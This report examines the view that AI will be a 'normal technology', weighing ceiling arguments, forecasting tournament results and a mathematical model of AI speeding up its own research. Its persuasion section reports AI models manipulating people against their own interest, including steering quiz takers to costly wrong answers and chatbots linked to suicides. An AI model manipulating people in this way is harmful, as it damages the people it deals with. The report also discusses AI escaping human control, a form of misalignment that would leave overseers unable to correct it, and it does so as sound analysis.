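# The view that AI will bring neither transformation nor catastrophe: its coherence and the evidence that would count against it

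## What the modest-impact view says and who holds it

The modest-impact view is that the benefits and dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) will both stay within the range of earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, the car and the internet. People who hold it expect neither explosive economic growth nor a disaster that ends or cripples humanity. They see limits on what AI systems can do, on how fast people can put them to use, or on how much harm the systems can do before people stop them. *AI as Normal Technology*, the best-known statement of the view, was written by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025.

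Much could go wrong with AI without counting against the view. Summarizing its proponents' case, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, lists what has historically been normal for a new technology: financial bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs, chaotic early years before safety rules catch up (as in coal mining and meatpacking), and arms races between attackers and defenders.

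### Four combinations of belief

People can expect either large or modest benefits from AI, and either large or modest dangers. All four combinations have had defenders in 2025 and 2026, or at least people who come close to holding them.

The team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI overtakes people at virtually every task within about two years, sees both large benefits and large dangers in AI. Three members of the team, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, later wrote a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. In it, the three say they expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade, possibly as far as "superintelligence, nanofactories, and Dyson swarms" (vast fleets of solar collectors around a star). They also think that solving alignment, the problem of training AI to act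 in line with human values, is extremely important, because they expect other means of control to fail as systems become superhuman. In *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Yascha Mounk describes this belief in both large benefits and large dangers as common in Silicon Valley. Mallaby agrees and recalls that worries about safety figured in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

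Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, expects a large benefit from AI and a modest danger. In *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, Williams told Mounk that AI is the start of a revolution at least as big as the Industrial Revolution and much faster. That claim covers AI's total impact, good and bad, and Williams attaches "enormous uncertainty" to nearly all of it, so the "probably" in the title should be taken seriously. Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, is blunter about the danger. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Kaplan told Mounk that extinction by AI is "a made-up risk" and compared it to the chance that aliens land tomorrow. Kaplan can dismiss this risk while still thinking AI is very capable, having also argued, by Mounk's account, that something like artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the breadth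 of human ability) may already exist.

Thompson comes nearest to the view that AI will bring modest benefit and large danger. Thompson wrote in May 2026 that, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, US growth was average and unemployment was under 5%, which fits the "normal" account. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They describe Thompson as accepting their argument about jobs, rejecting their argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and concluding that AI is abnormal enough to justify extraordinary regulation. Thompson is only a loose fit, because Thompson describes the economy so far, and a person who sees a slow start can still expect an enormous benefit later.

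The remaining combination, modest benefit with modest danger, is the modest-impact view, which Narayanan and Kapoor hold. In the joint statement that Asterisk published, they expect gradual year-on-year growth of the kind that electricity and the internet brought. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan writes of catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track." Neither of them would choose the word "modest", which here means modest compared with what the *AI 2027* team expects.

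### What counts as transformative and what as catastrophic

Without thresholds, two people can agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether to call AI transformative. One common definition of transformative AI is based on the size of its effects. The policy paper *Radical Optionality*, for instance, uses the term for AI that brings a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Narayanan would say that AI meets that standard. But the standard leaves out speed, which is most of what the two sides disagree about. In this report, "transformative benefit" therefore means gains far faster or larger than those from electricity or computing. The standard example is economic growth of 30% a year.

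Compound growth makes the gap between the forecasts larger than it looks. One extra percentage point of growth a year for 30 years leaves an economy about 35% larger than it would otherwise be. That is a large gain, but growth of 30% a year would multiply output tenfold in about nine years, compared with about 116 years at 2%, roughly the recent pace of the United States.

The economist Tyler Cowen's forecast is near the bottom of this scale. In a keynote summarized in *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), Cowen expects "human bottlenecks" to limit AI to raising growth from about 2% to about 2.5% a year. After 30 years, output would be about 16% larger than at 2% growth. The modest-impact view covers only part of the range between Cowen's forecast and growth of 30% a year. A rich economy that grew by 10% a year would double about every seven years. Nothing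 in the history of electricity or computing resembles that, so sustained growth of 10% would already refute the view's claim about benefit.

Catastrophic risk means the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A sensible threshold for mass death is hundreds of millions of deaths, more than any war has caused. Smaller disasters can be terrible and still fall within the range of harm that earlier technologies have caused.

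Predicting that growth will stay modest requires a judgment only about the likely course of events, but dismissing catastrophe as a serious worry also requires one about unlikely events, because even a 5% chance of extinction would be an enormous danger. Narayanan and Kapoor say in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that they describe the median outcome and have not tried to put probabilities on anything. A median is only the middle of the range of possibilities, so someone could share theirs and also believe that AI has a one-in-four chance of killing most people.

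Narayanan and Kapoor omit the numbers on principle. In a 2024 essay that *At a glance* lists among their most important, they argue that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They may well be right, but then their median forecast cannot support the claim about danger, which has to rest on separate arguments about why control and defense will hold.

### Two reasons for the same forecast

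The modest-impact view has two versions. In the capability version, AI systems will not become capable enough to cause transformation or catastrophe. In the diffusion version, AI may become very capable, but society adopts it slowly and keeps it under human control. (Diffusion is the gradual spread of a technology through an economy, including the reorganization of work around it.) A dramatic new AI result is direct evidence against the capability version but, on its face, is not evidence against the diffusion version.

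Narayanan and Kapoor hold the diffusion version. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that the impacts will be slow "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025 and interest in their essay surged, they told new supporters that they might have misunderstood it. They argued that neither a weak release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's confidence in the thesis.

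Their later statements fit this. In the joint statement of November 2025, they accepted that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system might outscore the best human experts on every capability benchmark cited in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, but they did not think this would make the underlying jobs easy to automate. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine learning conference in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) said that the economic potential of AI "is not gated by capability". On this account, existing models could transform the economy if people spent a couple of decades making them reliable, connecting them to other systems and changing the rules that restrict their use.

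Still, several of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims are about what AI will not be able to do. In the guide, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest. They also call superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people in nearly all cognitive tasks) incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. In the Asterisk statement, they expect that people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

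Narayanan and Kapoor also agree that the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful if companies develop and deploy "strong AGI" within a decade. The joint statement defines strong AGI as systems that learn, adapt and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do so faster and more cheaply. In his keynote, Narayanan similarly says the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same.

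Together, these statements describe a diffusion version of the view that depends on an assumption about AI's capabilities. This version is compatible with AI becoming extremely good at many tasks, but it holds only if AI can't soon take over the slow human work of adapting to AI. A system that could pick up new duties as readily as a person would need much less of the reorganizing that makes diffusion slow.

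Other writers support parts of the diffusion version without holding all of it. Cowen's point about bottlenecks is a forecast about growth, which doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous. Lee Vinsel writes in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable", but this describes only adoption.

It is harder to find people who clearly hold the capability version. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues for something close to its central premise. She says that "artificial intelligence" is a label for separate, purpose-built systems, and that the variety of things they do creates an illusion of one thing that can learn flexibly. Her argument is about what the systems are, and it would be unfair to attribute a forecast of growth or catastrophe to her. The AI researcher François Chollet, whom Thompson quotes, says that AI still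 "cannot operate without supervision" and cannot yet perform a single job from 2022 from end to end, but these are claims about the present. The capability version is still worth examining because the diffusion version borrows from it.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor claim

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay "AI as Normal Technology" presents the statement that AI is normal technology as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it.

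In the modest-impact view, AI is a tool, and thinking of it as a humanlike intelligence is neither accurate nor useful for understanding its effects on society. The prediction is that large economic and social effects will arrive over decades, while people and organizations keep control and spend more and more of their working time directing and checking AI. The prescription is to keep AI a tool under human control without drastic policies. Governments should build resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, instead of trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

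Narayanan and Kapoor limit their prediction to a world with AI far more advanced than today's and decline to say what comes after it. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have foreseen electricity or computers. So they do not claim that AI will stay within the old range forever.

Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI will transform the world quickly, but they describe the size of its eventual effects much as their opponents do. In the 2026 keynote, Narayanan puts AI "on the scale of the industrial revolution", a grander comparison than the electricity and internet of the original essay, and insists that he and Kapoor are not AI skeptics. In the joint statement, they expect that AI could in the long run automate most cognitive tasks, as machines took over most physical ones. They reject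 a sudden break, with growth rates that no earlier technology produced. They therefore deny that AI will bring transformative benefit if that means growth of 30% a year, but they could affirm it under the threshold in *Radical Optionality*, provided nobody sets a deadline.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that humans will stay in control is partly a forecast that people will take good advice. They write in the guide that many of the limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be) external to those systems", and somebody has to maintain the limits that should exist. Narayanan considers the idea of AI owning and running companies already dystopian, whether or not the AI is aligned, and says that preventing it will take policy, politics and hard work, with no guarantee of success. If people ignored the advice and disaster followed, the forecast would have failed even if the advice looked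 wise.

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call the core of their thesis "almost tautological" and "a very weak claim". It describes a causal chain in which AI does good or harm when people deploy it, many steps after a laboratory develops it, and people can shape the result at every step. Few would object to that, and the *AI 2027* authors accept that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI. But the forecasts that Narayanan and Kapoor draw from the chain are strong claims. Someone could accept every link and still think that AI will get through the whole chain in five years, so the claim that it will take decades needs evidence about how long each step lasts.

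### The dispute over "normal"

Many readers think "normal" is the wrong word. Their most obvious complaint is that a future in which AI can do most cognitive work, and the typical job consists of supervising it, does not sound like the arrival of an ordinary technology. Narayanan's own descriptions support this complaint. In his World Bank slides he describes "a near-total redefinition of work", and the abstract for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab seminar *Adapting to the Transformation of Knowledge Work* (2026) opens by calling the automation of most cognitive labor a possibility "worth taking seriously".

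Critics also object to the comparison with electricity. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) argues that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Thompson has a related worry that AI's risks are hard to judge from past patterns because it develops abilities its developers did not foresee. The essay *AI is not normal technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labor market will be unrecognizable in 2035. But its author thinks this is the wrong question and would rather ask whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any other technology has.

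The word "normal" also draws criticism from the opposite side, from people who want schools to refuse AI and object to a word that can make its presence sound settled. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk to educators, Audrey Watters (2026) compares the word with the title of the authors' previous book, *AI Snake Oil*, and finds a marked change of rhetoric.

Narayanan and Kapoor have made some concessions about the word "normal". They explain in the guide that they never intended it to mean mundane or predictable, and they cite chatbot companions and "AI psychosis" as social effects that surprised nearly everyone. They also don't divide technologies into normal and abnormal ones. The title has no "a" before "normal" because they mean the thesis to cover everything that people call AI, not only particular kinds such as large language models. Ideally, they say, they would have called the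 essay "AI as Technology", but they kept "normal" to mark a contrast with people who treat AI as an exception to everything we know from the history of technology.

That seems a fair defense of the idea, but it defends the word "normal" less well. The surge of readers after GPT-5 suggests that many people took "normal" to mean "not very capable", which is the capability version of the view, and its authors reject it. The label also makes it easy to infer that because AI will spread as earlier technologies did, it is about as dangerous as they were. These are separate claims, and the authors themselves say that someone can coherently accept their economic argument without accepting their argument about safety.

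### The limits the view relies on

The modest-impact view depends on several proposed limits to what AI can do and how fast. Some concern intelligence itself. If people already forecast elections about as well as anyone could, for example, a more intelligent machine could do little better. Others would slow AI's improvement of itself, because research needs judgment that is hard to check automatically and data that must come from the outside world. New capabilities also take time to come into use, while firms build products, workers learn them, and organizations and laws change. Even after extensive automation, the tasks that AI cannot do may hold back growth in the rest of the economy. The limits on harm are different, chiefly human control over what AI systems may do and defenses against people who misuse them. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI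 2027* team disputes much the same list, rejecting the claims that diffusion will be slow, that progress has strict speed limits, that superintelligence can be dismissed, and that control without alignment is enough. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their reply to Thompson that an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. Slow adoption may therefore delay AI's benefits without doing much to delay its harms.

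## Limits on what greater intelligence can achieve

A task has a ceiling when, past some level of ability, more intelligence no longer improves the result. In noughts and crosses, for example, two careful children will always draw, and so would a careful child and the most capable machine imaginable. A ceiling supports the modest-impact view only if people already perform close to it. Chess also has a ceiling, since perfect play exists, but the best computers turned out to be much better than the best human players.

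Narayanan and Kapoor think that few real-world tasks leave as much room to outperform humans as chess does. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan says that "a surprising number of tasks" are like predicting the weather, with inherent limits that people have almost reached.

### Outcomes that nobody could predict

Narayanan gives the example of precisely forecasting the weather for a day a year from now. He calls this basically a mathematical impossibility because weather is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially.

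Every weather forecast starts from slightly inaccurate measurements. The forecast becomes useless once its error reaches some size *E*, roughly the difference between the weather on two random days in the same season. If the error starts at size *e* and doubles every *d* days, it reaches *E* after *d* × log₂(*E*/*e*) days. Measuring twice as accurately therefore extends the forecast by only *d* days.

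Weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Suppose, for illustration, that errors double every two days. Extending the forecast from 15 days to 365 would then require halving the initial error 175 more times, which means measurements about 5 × 10⁵² times as precise. Cleverer analysis can't make up for the missing precision, because the information isn't in the data.

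The argument from chaos is strong because it doesn't depend on how well anyone has forecast so far, but it covers less than it may seem to. Because of chaos, nobody can know whether it will rain in Seoul on a particular afternoon next year, though they can know that July will be warmer than January. Chaos also doesn't limit how good the city's drains can be, so the city can still prevent most of the damage from a flood it can't predict.

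Elections and wars don't follow known equations as the atmosphere does, so the comparison with weather needs separate support. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to "irreducible error", the part of a forecaster's error that comes from randomness in the events themselves. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. If an event has a true chance *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). A skilled forecaster can reduce the first term to zero but can't change the second, which is 0.21 for an event with a 70% chance.

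The "true chance" of an event is hard to define because it depends on what the forecaster knows. A coin toss is 50-50 for someone who bets before the throw, but someone with high-speed footage of the coin leaving the thumb could predict the result much better. Similarly, the irreducible error in forecasting an election depends on which polls, records and private conversations a forecaster can see, and on how much the forecaster can infer from them. There is a minimum error for any given body of evidence, but a more able forecaster might find more evidence, and nobody knows how low the minimum would then be.

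### Knowledge that only slow experiments yield

Narayanan also points out that the hard part of developing a medical treatment is the clinical trials, which often require thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. A superintelligence developing a cure for cancer would still have to wait for the trial results.

Trials are slow partly because some outcomes take years to observe. Measuring five-year survival takes at least five years. Trials are large because patients vary so much that a modest benefit shows up only in a big group. If a disease kills 10% of patients and a drug reduces that to 8%, a trial needs about 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That number comes from statistics, so a more intelligent trial designer could do little to reduce it.

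A better drug could greatly reduce the number of patients needed. If the drug cut deaths to 5%, about 430 patients in each group would be enough. More intelligence could therefore help by choosing better drugs to test, which could also save many wasted years, since most drugs that enter trials fail. With enough patients and money, people could run many more trials at once. Each drug would still take years, but testing a hundred good drugs side by side would make for an extraordinary decade in medicine. The length of trials therefore sets a minimum delay for each treatment but would not much limit the total benefit.

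Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about social science. They expect that new knowledge about people and organizations will often require experiments on them, and that societies won't and shouldn't allow those experiments to expand rapidly. The AI Futures Project team replies that the amount of evidence a learner needs isn't fixed. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, while self-driving cars took more than two decades, so the team concludes that there must be much more efficient ways to learn from experience than those the cars used. It adds that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, from which a more efficient learner might learn a lot about people.

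That is a good reply about driving but a weaker one about drugs, because no existing data contain the five-year results of a drug that nobody has taken. Economic policy is probably somewhere in between. Economists may be able to learn more from old data, but those data provide only weak evidence of how people would respond to a policy that no government has tried.

### How close people are to the limit

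Most of the dispute is about tasks that people supposedly already do about as well as possible. The AI Futures Project team accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason why human performance should be the limit. The team also doubts that there is a single human level, because exceptional people keep surpassing the previous best, and better tools and methods then raise the record further.

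Forecasting is one example of a possible limit. Psychologists have identified "superforecasters", a small group who predict events far better than others do. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what wouldn't about as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. The AI Futures Project team suggests that someone writing in 1980 would have put the limit at the accuracy of professional pundits, and someone writing in 2010 at that of individual superforecasters. Both guesses would have been too low. Still, the team concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that there may not be much room left for improvement.

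Narayanan and Kapoor explain chess as a game in which some important human limitations, notably speed, matter unusually much. *AI is not normal technology* offers protein structure prediction as a counterexample. It says that human methods levelled off at about 40% accuracy before AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, reached about 90%, and it argues that speed wasn't the obstacle. The mathematical proofs that AI produced in 2026 are further cases in which experts had been stuck, but not because they had reached the limit of what was possible.

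When progress on a problem levels off, the people working on it can't tell whether they have reached their own limits or the limits of the problem. In the years before AlphaFold, protein researchers could have plausibly argued that they were close to the lowest error any method could achieve.

### Whether people with AI can keep pace with AI alone

Narayanan has a second argument for the many tasks that clearly have room for improvement. He says that in the vast majority of tasks, human performance "is not limited by our biology" but by learning and tools. AI is one of those tools, so as it improves, the people who use it improve too, and Narayanan thinks they can stay ahead of AI that acts alone.

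His evidence for the premise about biology is a thought experiment in which a visitor from the ancient past finds people today superintelligent, although human brains have hardly changed. This shows that learning and tools matter enormously, but not that biology matters little, because it compares people with nearly the same biology. The AI Futures Project team instead compares Mozart with a tree shrew, whose biology is so different that no amount of education would close the gap.

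The next premise is that better AI counts as better human performance. *AI is not normal technology* calls this "approximately true by construction". If the unit being judged is always a person plus an AI, every improvement in the AI improves the unit, however little the person contributes. This definition is harmless when the question is how much humanity can achieve, but it can't show whether the person still adds anything, which is what matters for jobs and control.

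The remaining premise is that a person and an AI together do at least as well as the AI alone. The person can always match the AI by accepting its answers, but overruling it helps only if the person knows when to do so. Suppose an AI gets 95 questions out of 100 right, and its supervisor overrules it on ten, correcting four mistakes but spoiling six right answers. The pair then gets 93 right.

After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team. He argued until at least 2017 that such teams beat the strongest computers. According to *AI is not normal technology*, the human partner had become useless by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a human chess player can now hardly do better than defer to the machine, so their position depends on chess being unusual in this respect.

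Studies of assisted forecasters don't settle whether people can improve on AI's forecasts. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by the forecasting platform Metaculus, cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, made human forecasters 24–28% more accurate. To show that people also help AI, an experiment would have to compare assisted forecasters with the best AI forecaster working alone. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the best answer is superforecasters plus AI. That may well be true at present, when the two are about equally good and may make different mistakes, but it becomes less likely as the gap in accuracy between them grows.

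Speed is a further difficulty, even where the person's judgment is good, because an AI that has to wait for a person's approval will sometimes lose to one that doesn't. Narayanan answers that people shouldn't let AI act alone in ways that threaten their control. That is sensible advice, but it changes the claim, because people would then stay ahead by restricting AI rather than through their own ability.

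### The forecasting prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor base their predictions about forecasting and persuasion on these arguments. Both predictions date from April 2025 and appear in Part II of their essay, in a passage that the AI Futures Project team quotes. On forecasting, they predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at calling elections and other geopolitical events, least of all when those people work in teams and have some basic software to help them.

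The prediction has no deadline, so evidence could refute it but never conclusively confirm it. It also has no threshold for how large a lead would be meaningful.

FutureEval, a series of tournaments on Metaculus, comes close to the test they describe. *FutureEval Spring Results* sets out the design of the round that began in January 2026. Ten "Pros", whom Metaculus chooses for their excellent records, forecast 99 questions that AI bots also answered. The bots are programs that typically search the news and ask one or more language models for a probability. Metaculus formed a team from the ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots answered during the last hour and a half and couldn't see what the Pros had said.

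The events were still in the future, which matters because, as *AI Forecasting in 2026* explains, several earlier claims of superhuman forecasting were based on questions whose answers were already known. The models could have picked up those answers from their training data or from search results.

On a yes-or-no question that turns out "yes", the bot team's score is 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability). A negative average means that the Pros did better. If the Pros gave the true outcome a probability of 70%, a score of −20 would mean that the bots gave it about 57%, and a score of −1.25 would mean about 69%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average score for each round:

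| Round | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Statistically significant lead for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots almost closed the gap with the Pros in about a year. Wilson published the summer result on December 1, 2026, and the Pros' remaining lead is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The bots may be slightly better. In the spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so a large lead for the bots was unlikely. The summer result is less precise, and its p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way. In the individual rankings, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten in the summer, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

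A second test produced a similar result. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. The p-value for the best of them, from the startup Cassi AI, was 0.41. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which make up half of the benchmark.

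But the human baseline in this comparison is weak. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays the same. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute itself says that the extrapolation grows less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

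*The Copier Line* raises a different problem. Forecasters on ForecastBench can see the market price for each market question, and none of the 527 in the paper's analysis demonstrably beat it. A system could therefore do well on these questions largely by repeating the price. This is also some evidence for a ceiling, or at least for a level that is very hard to exceed. However, Hindustan Times reports that a developer of the forecasting startup Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, which suggests that market prices can be beaten. But this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and the biggest winners will include many who were lucky.

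AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026. But the people who entered weren't necessarily the best human forecasters, and they competed as individuals.

As of December 2026, the forecasting prediction still holds, but only barely, because AI has caught up with teams of trained people and hasn't clearly passed them. These tournaments also mix geopolitics with business, sport, technology and other subjects, so they don't isolate the kind of question that Narayanan and Kapoor named. They cover events a few months away at most, while many governments and companies care about the next several years.

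It is harder to tell from the result whether forecasting has a ceiling near the human level, because the bots should catch up with humans either way. The difference would appear only afterwards, when a ceiling would stop them from improving further. The bots' improvement between the spring and summer of 2026 wasn't statistically significant, which is consistent with a ceiling, but one flat season is very little evidence. Even if the bots do level off, the reason might be that they learned from human writing and read much the same news as the Pros.

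The speed of the catch-up does count against the view that AI lacked some ingredient of good judgment. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he says they are now close. *AI is not normal technology*, published only months before the July result, cited a projection that AI would reach parity in mid-2027.

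### The persuasion prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor make "the same prediction" for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". Most of the usual evidence on persuasion doesn't test this. They discuss the tests in "Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities". In some, researchers asked people whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI, so people risked nothing by being persuaded. Others asked for a small sacrifice, such as giving up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably conclude that such tests provide little evidence about whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

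*AI is not normal technology* says that the persuasion prediction is already failing. It cites a controlled 2025 study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in which 900 people took part in one-on-one debates. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponents, it was more persuasive than human debaters 64% of the time, excluding ties. But changing your mind in a debate isn't the same as acting against your own interest, and the human debaters weren't trained persuaders.

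Another experiment from 2025, by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, comes closer. People took an online quiz and earned more money for correct answers. A persuader, either Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person offered cash for succeeding, tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. Claude was more successful than the human persuaders, even when it was persuading quiz takers against their own interest by pushing wrong answers that cost them money. However, the sums were small and the human persuaders were again ordinary participants.

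The essay also cites much more serious evidence, namely suicides that people have linked to chatbots and a man whom a Replika chatbot may have encouraged in an attempt to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. If the chatbots did contribute, AI can influence people towards terrible acts. These cases can't show that it does so better than a trained person would, because they include no comparison, and human manipulators have also driven people to suicide and murder.

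None of this refutes the prediction as worded, which is about trained people and, as Narayanan and Kapoor read it, acts with high stakes for the person being persuaded. But the experiments are some evidence against it. Models that are now old persuaded better than untrained people, in one case at the participants' expense, and Narayanan and Kapoor would need some reason to think that this advantage disappears when the human persuader has training or the stakes rise. It may disappear, since people become more careful when they have more to lose, but this is hard to test because no ethical experiment would try to talk people into seriously harming themselves. Fraud might offer better evidence, if investigators could compare how much money AI and experienced human swindlers take from similar victims.

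### What a general ceiling argument would need

Even if both predictions hold forever, they provide little evidence about other tasks. Elections are hard to predict because the result depends on millions of voters' decisions and on events that haven't happened yet. Finding a flaw in software is hard for different reasons. The flaw is already there, and someone who looks carefully enough can find it. If people are close to the limit in predicting elections, that is no reason to think they are close to it in finding software flaws.

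A general argument would have to show where the limits are without inferring them from the best human performance. Chaos theory does this for weather. Nobody has done anything comparable for most kinds of work, including engineering, hacking and scientific research, and Narayanan's "surprising number of tasks" is an impression. The number of tasks also isn't quite the right measure, because even if people were near the limit in 95% of them, the other 5% could include the ones that determine how fast an economy grows or how much damage an attacker can do.

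The argument would also have to account for other ways of reaching the same goal. An AI that can't persuade an official to hand over a password may be able to guess it, steal it or pay someone else for it. Similarly, a company that can't forecast demand any better may be able to shorten its production time so that forecasts matter less.

A limit on how good forecasts can be also does not limit how cheap or plentiful they can become. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. Even if AI never became better than the Pros, organizations could still get expert-level forecasts for thousands of small decisions that nobody would now pay an expert to consider.

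## Limits on AI's ability to speed up its own development

Very few fields have a proven limit on performance just above the human level, so AI's effects depend heavily on how quickly it improves. AI could speed up its own improvement, because developing AI is largely cognitive work and AI systems already do some of it.

The feedback loop starts when a company trains a model and gives it to its researchers, who use it to write code, run experiments and look for ideas. Some experiments turn up better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same amount of computing power, or compute. The company uses those algorithms to train its next model. If that model is also a better research assistant, the next round goes faster. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether this loop could produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which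 AI progress keeps accelerating even if a company stops adding researchers and chips.

Some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI development, while others reserve it for fully autonomous growth, according to a 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In the loosest sense it began long ago, but no company has reported it in the strictest sense. It is therefore more useful to ask how strong the feedback is than whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

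On the modest-impact view, the loop will slow down at the steps that AI can't speed up. One such step is running experiments, which is limited by compute. Testing an idea about how to train models usually means training some, so testing many ideas takes many chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%.

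Experiments also take time, and having an AI write the code faster doesn't shorten a six-week training run. Some of the work also requires judgment, such as deciding which question is worth a six-week run or noticing that a promising approach has failed. Companies can train AI intensively on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check easily, but nobody has a program that reliably grades research judgment.

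In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan appeal to Amdahl's law, which says that the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If AI does 80 days' worth of a 100-day project a hundred times as fast, the project still takes 20.8 days. That is about five times as fast, and speeding up the AI's share further would save less than a day. They add that some bottlenecks become visible only after others disappear. For example, few people worried about electricity for data centers until companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the centers.

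### A simple model of the loop

Let A be the capability of AI systems and R the total research effort that has gone into them so far, and suppose that A = R^r. The exponent r measures how strongly capability responds to research, since doubling R multiplies A by 2^r. Suppose AI does all the research, so that the effort per year is proportional to A. Each doubling of A then needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, but the AI doing the work is twice as productive. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

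| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First four doublings, if the first takes a year | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1, 2, 4 and 8 years | 1,023 years |
| 1 | the same | 1 year each | 10 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 1, 0.71, 0.5 and 0.35 years | 3.3 years |

With r = 0.5, AI keeps improving itself but more and more slowly, because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI's ability to find them. With r = 1, growth is exponential. With r = 2, the model implies infinitely many doublings within about three and a half years. That can't happen, so some limit missing from the model would have to slow progress, but AI could improve a great deal first.

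Compute is the most obvious missing limit. If the AI systems share a fixed supply of chips for experiments, doubling their ability will less than double their research output. Suppose it multiplies output by 2^s, with s between 0 and 1. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − s) times as long as the last, and progress accelerates only if r × s is greater than 1. At s = 0.5, even r = 2 gives only steady exponential growth. If compute is a complete bottleneck, s is 0 and progress slows whatever r is.

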